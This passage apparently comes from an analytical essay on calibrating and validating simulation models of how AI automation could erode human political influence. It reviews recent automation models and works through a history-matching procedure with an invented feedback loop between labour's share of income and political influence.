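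| Welfare states after mass armies | Social spending up from 15% to 20% of GDP | About 40 years | No general decline |
| Robots and voting | More support for the radical right; possibly about a point in close US states | A few years | Unknown |
| Arrival of Fox News | Republican vote up 0.4 to 0.7 points | Up to 4 years | Unknown |

The second and fifth rows count against the disempowerment thesis, and they are as useful as the rows that support it. If a simulator were fitted only to oil dictatorships, the data would not rule out an extremely strong coupling between dependence and influence. Norway and the welfare states set an upper limit on the strength of that coupling, just as the high-wage episode set one in the elite-share example.

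Suppose that ending conscription would eventually cost citizens c points of influence on a scale of 100, and that a fraction r of the remaining loss occurs each year. After 50 years the loss is

c × [1 − (1 − r)⁵⁰]

With c = 20 and r = 5 per cent, citizens would have lost about 18 points by now. If historians are confident that the loss since 1973 is below 2 points, then r must be below about 0.2 per cent when c is 20, or r could still be 5 per cent if c is only about 2. A range of combinations of c and r fits this evidence about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. If c is small, people keep most of their influence, whereas if r is small, they lose it over centuries, or sooner if AI also speeds up the decline.

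The model's structure could also be wrong. Perhaps people lose little influence when rulers stop needing them in one way, and their influence collapses only when rulers stop needing them in several ways at once. That rule would fit Norway, which still needs its workers, and the countries that gave up conscription but still needed taxpayers. To distinguish this rule from a weak coupling, a modeller would need cases in which rulers stopped needing their people's labour, taxes and soldiers at about the same time. The Gulf monarchies come closest, but they import much of their labour and never had democratic institutions to lose.

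## Testing a model of lost human influence against history

Since 2025, researchers have built several simulators of how automation changes incomes, wealth and human skills. They mostly take parameter values from studies of present-day economies or try a wide range of values. They did not fit any of the models below to an episode in which a group's labour lost its value, and most of the models leave out how such a loss affects political influence.

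### Values taken from present-day studies

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) examines which taxes could reach the profits from AI. The model has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and machines' share of tasks rises from 50 to about 95 per cent. Each household earns its own rate of return on its wealth. Panel studies, which follow the same households over time, provide the spread of these returns (a standard deviation of five percentage points) and their persistence (about 92 per cent of a household's advantage carries over to the next year).

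With these values and no government, the richest 1 per cent of simulated households own about 24 per cent of the wealth and the richest 10 per cent own about 53 per cent. Wossnig considers this realistic for advanced economies, although the Federal Reserve estimates that the top tenth of Americans own about two thirds of US wealth. The comparison is a useful check, because a spread of three or seven points would have given the top 1 per cent 12 or 39 per cent of the wealth, respectively. But it tests a distribution that has settled down, which many paths could lead to, so the match is little evidence about what happens while machines are taking over work.

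Wossnig also runs a global sensitivity analysis, which varies many parameters together and measures how much each contributes to the variation in an output. A parameter's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that involves that parameter, alone or in combination with others. For wealth inequality, the spread of returns has an index of about 0.61 and their persistence 0.24. For the government's net worth, the ease with which machines can replace workers has an index of about 1.0, and every other parameter is close to zero. Better evidence would help most for the parameters with the highest indices, but the indices depend on the range that the modeller allows each parameter and don't show that the chosen values are right.

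When machines displace workers, some of the effect appears as unemployment and the rest as lower wages. In a separate check, Wossnig sets the unemployment share at 0.3, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, and calls it the least well supported of the check's parameters. Varying it across that range changes the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points. History could help estimate this share, since the hand-loom weavers mostly lost pay while some of the telephone operators lost work.

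Nobody in Wossnig's model votes or lobbies, and the experimenter sets the tax rates. The owners of AI can move profits abroad to avoid a tax, but they cannot use their wealth to get it repealed. Wealth therefore has no effect on political influence in the model, and comparing the model with wealth data could not show whether that is a mistake.

### Representative values and wide scans

In *The Human Utility Factor*, Kandasamy (2026) proposes a welfare score that regulators could use to limit automation. The score is the product of separate scores for agency, wellbeing and economic stability. Agency here means free time, employment and adequate pay, so it excludes political influence. Kandasamy represents the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries by fixed parameter values, then calculates the score for 75,000 combinations of automation, redistribution and employment.

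In the paper's main validation, simulated agents using the formula's own solution settled within 0.2 hours a week of the level of automation that maximises the score. This checks the algebra and the code but does not test the model against observations of a real society. The policy advice depends heavily on the parameter values. According to the paper, any automation lowers welfare if redistribution is below a certain threshold. For the United States, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.24 with the listed values, but the plotted results show one near 0.42. Kandasamy also acknowledges that parameters the model holds fixed would change along with automation.

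In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, Tritsaris (2025) runs a growth model over wide parameter ranges, without fitting it to a particular economy, and uses machine learning to rank the parameters by their effects. In the model, labour's share of income depends strongly on the amount of capital per worker, while wages respond more to the stock of knowledge. A scan like this is a good first step before history matching because it identifies the parameters worth constraining, but it does not rule out any parameter values.

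*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) states that its calibration "is not a structural estimation exercise". It rejects parameter values if the simulated markets fail to clear, which tests the model's internal consistency. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) models politics as economic pressure that one state puts on another, but its parameters are illustrative. It leaves estimating them, and any validation against historical episodes, to later work.

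### Two models fitted to data over time

A model of human skills comes closer to a historical fit. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a feedback between human capability H and the share of tasks D that people delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

People learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do, and forget at a rate β as they delegate. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI is more capable than people, so losing skill leads to more delegation. In the simulations, human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert level.

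Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to average mathematics scores in PISA, an international school test, from 2003 to 2022, using the spread of mobile internet as a proxy for delegation. With the average for rich countries, any learning rate α from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted equally well. They then used data from 15 countries where internet use had grown at different speeds, which narrowed α to between 0.008 and 0.038. A longer series of averages probably could not have narrowed the range this much.

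However, they fed internet use into the model as data, so the fit did not test the second equation, without which the model has no loop and no collapse. They accept that the evidence supports the model's rates of decay but not its threshold.

The fit is also less impressive than it looks. On the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, the model scores 521 with three parameters, against 547 for a simpler curve with 16 parameters and 541 for another with 30. But the count of three leaves out the starting level that the model's equation needs for each country. Including these 15 extra parameters would raise its score to about 590, the worst of the three.

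Park and colleagues place Roman slavery, the Industrial Revolution and pocket calculators on a chart according to how cheap each was and how much human work it replaced, which they call its scope. They give slaves a scope of 60 per cent and early machines 5 per cent. They acknowledge that these figures are order-of-magnitude guesses, and nobody has measured how much skill Roman citizens lost.

Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) provide a better example of testing in *Economic World Model*, although their simulator of the American economy is not about automation. They started it in 2014, tuned it to the years 2015–2019 and then measured its errors in 2020–2025. Tuning reduced the error by 45 per cent in the runs used for tuning, by 33 per cent in new runs of the same years with different random numbers, and by only 17 per cent in the later years. Some of the apparent gain therefore came from matching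 chance variation, and some probably from matching features of 2015–2019 that did not last.

The pandemic makes 2020–2025 a harsh test, but a forecast of advanced AI also covers a period unlike the one its data came from. Mi and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under one policy may fail under the next. A coupling strength estimated from past data could fail in the same way.

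### A procedure for a model of lost influence

To test a model of gradual disempowerment against history, the modeller has to:

1. list every coupling strength with its units, including any that a simpler model would set to zero;
2. write down which historical patterns could constrain each one, and ask experts for wide bounds on the rest;
3. fix the targets, their errors, the model discrepancy and the cutoff before the first run;
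4. put one episode aside;
5. rule out every set of parameter values that misses a target by more than the cutoff allows;
6. run the surviving sets on the episode put aside, and compare the results with what happened;
7. run the forecast with all the surviving sets, and report the whole range;
8. name the parameters whose ranges are about as wide as they were at the start.

The second step shows how uneven the evidence is.

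| Coupling | Patterns that could constrain it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Automation to labour's share of income | British wages and output, 1780–1840; US robots | Automation of most kinds of work at once |
| Labour's share to political influence | Dictatorships with oil; democracies after mass armies | Democracies that need few workers |
| Political influence to labour's share | Taxes and social spending after workers gained the vote | Whether losing influence undoes what gaining it achieved |
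| Lost work to resistance | Swing riots; robots and voting | Whether governments then restrict automation |
| AI-made culture to political influence | Fox News and German radio, where people made the content | Nearly everything |

The held-out episode should be one of the most extreme, because the forecast will extrapolate beyond all the historical episodes. A small displacement is an easy test for a model fitted to large ones. To limit the effect of hindsight, a historian should choose the episode and prepare its figures separately. If the model fails, the modeller can add the episode to the targets and revise the model, but must then test it on a new episode.

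### A loop between income and influence

An invented example with two couplings shows what the procedure can deliver. Measure labour's share of national income in percentage points, and people's political influence on a scale of 100. Suppose automation first lowers labour's share by s points. Each point of income share lost costs people a points of influence. Each point of influence lost then lowers labour's share by a further b points, for example because unions lose their legal protection. If S is the total fall in labour's share,

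S = s + abS, so S = s/(1 − ab)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, an initial 10-point fall in labour's share reduces influence by 5 points, which lowers labour's share by another 3 points. Influence then falls by another 1.5 points, and so on. The falls in labour's share add up to 14.3 points, so the loop multiplies the initial shock by 1.43.

Suppose experts estimate that a is between 0.2 and 0.8 and b is between 0.3 and 0.9. The multiplier then lies between 1.06 and 3.6, so a shock of 10 points could grow into a fall of 10.6 to 36 points. Now suppose historians establish that no past shock more than doubled. The multiplier can then be at most 2, so ab can be at most 0.5, and the largest possible fall is 20 points instead of 36.

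This pattern nearly halves the worst case, but it removes only about a tenth of the area that the experts allowed and doesn't narrow the range of either parameter. For example, a can still be 0.8 if b is 0.6, and b can still be 0.9 if a is 0.5. A modeller who reported only the surviving range of each parameter would wrongly conclude that they had learned nothing from history. The eighth step of the procedure should therefore cover combinations such as ab as well as single parameters.

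The limit of 2 also assumes that historians could follow each shock until its effects had stopped growing. If one trip around the loop takes a decade or more, because it has to pass through elections and legislation, many records will end too early. After two trips, the multiplier has reached only 1 + ab + (ab)². If that partial multiplier never exceeded 2, ab could be as high as 0.62 and the eventual multiplier as high as 2.6.

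To separate a from b, the modeller needs a pattern that involves only one of them. Suppose the records do cover the whole process, and in one episode labour's share fell by 6 points while influence fell by 3 (standard deviation 0.3). A cutoff of 3 then leaves a between 0.35 and 0.65. The historical records have not narrowed the range of b, which is still 0.3 to 0.9. The forecast for a 10-point shock is now a fall of 11 to 20 points.

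Suppose the held-out episode began with a shock of 5 points. The surviving pairs predict a total fall of 5.6 to 10 points. If the recorded fall is 12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, every pair misses by at least four standard deviations. Either something else lowered labour's share or the couplings were stronger in that episode than in the others. A recorded fall of 8 points would fit the model but support it only weakly, because any fall between about 4 and 11.5 points would have passed.

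### If AI strengthens the coupling

This assumes that a and b keep their historical values. The disempowerment thesis gives a reason to doubt that for a. If AI makes striking, refusing military service or withholding taxes less effective, each point of lost income will reduce influence more than before. The table shows the multiplier for three pairs that the history match did not rule out.

| a | b | Historical multiplier | If a grows by half | If a doubles |
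|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | no limit |

In the last cell ab equals 1, so each trip around the loop lowers labour's share by as much as the one before. The fall would continue until labour's share reached zero or something outside the model stopped it. The three pairs look fairly similar in the historical record, but their forecasts differ enormously once the coupling changes. An error in the historical estimate that hardly matters for explaining the past could therefore determine whether the predicted fall ever levels off.

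Both couplings could also grow together. If a and b each rose by 41 per cent, their product would double, which is enough to remove the limit for the third pair. A coupling could also weaken. If people received a secure income from publicly owned capital and kept their political rights, a fall in labour's share might reduce their influence less than it did in the past, which would shrink the multiplier.

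Oil's effect on democracy is a precedent for a coupling that changes over time. The effect became detectable only after governments took over the profits, so a modeller who had fitted only the earlier decades would have estimated a coupling of about zero and been wrong about the later ones. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026), which infers couplings between social and economic systems from data, accordingly treats them as "structural tendencies" whose effects depend on political institutions.

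The modeller can allow for this by adding a parameter g, the factor by which AI multiplies a, so that the forecast multiplier becomes 1/(1 − gab). Past episodes cannot constrain g directly, so its range has to come from experts. The modeller should report the forecast separately for several values of g, because averaging over them would hide that the forecast has no limit for some values.

The same formula shows how strong the historical evidence would have to be to be reassuring. If a might double, keeping the future multiplier at 2 or below requires ab to be at most 0.25, which corresponds to a historical multiplier of 1.33. Historians would have to show that past shocks never grew by more than a third, which would be very difficult because the records of wages and political influence are so uncertain.

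A historical fit can therefore justify a conditional forecast. In this example, a shock will at most double if the couplings stay as they were, and the product ab would have to at least double before the loop ran away. The second statement is probably more useful because it gives people something to watch for. If later data showed that a given loss of income was reducing workers' influence by one and a half times as much as it used to, the limit on the shock's growth would have risen from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4, and there would still be time to act. The fit cannot justify saying that a runaway loss of influence is unlikely, because that depends on how much AI changes the couplings, and all the episodes used for the fit happened before AI could change them.
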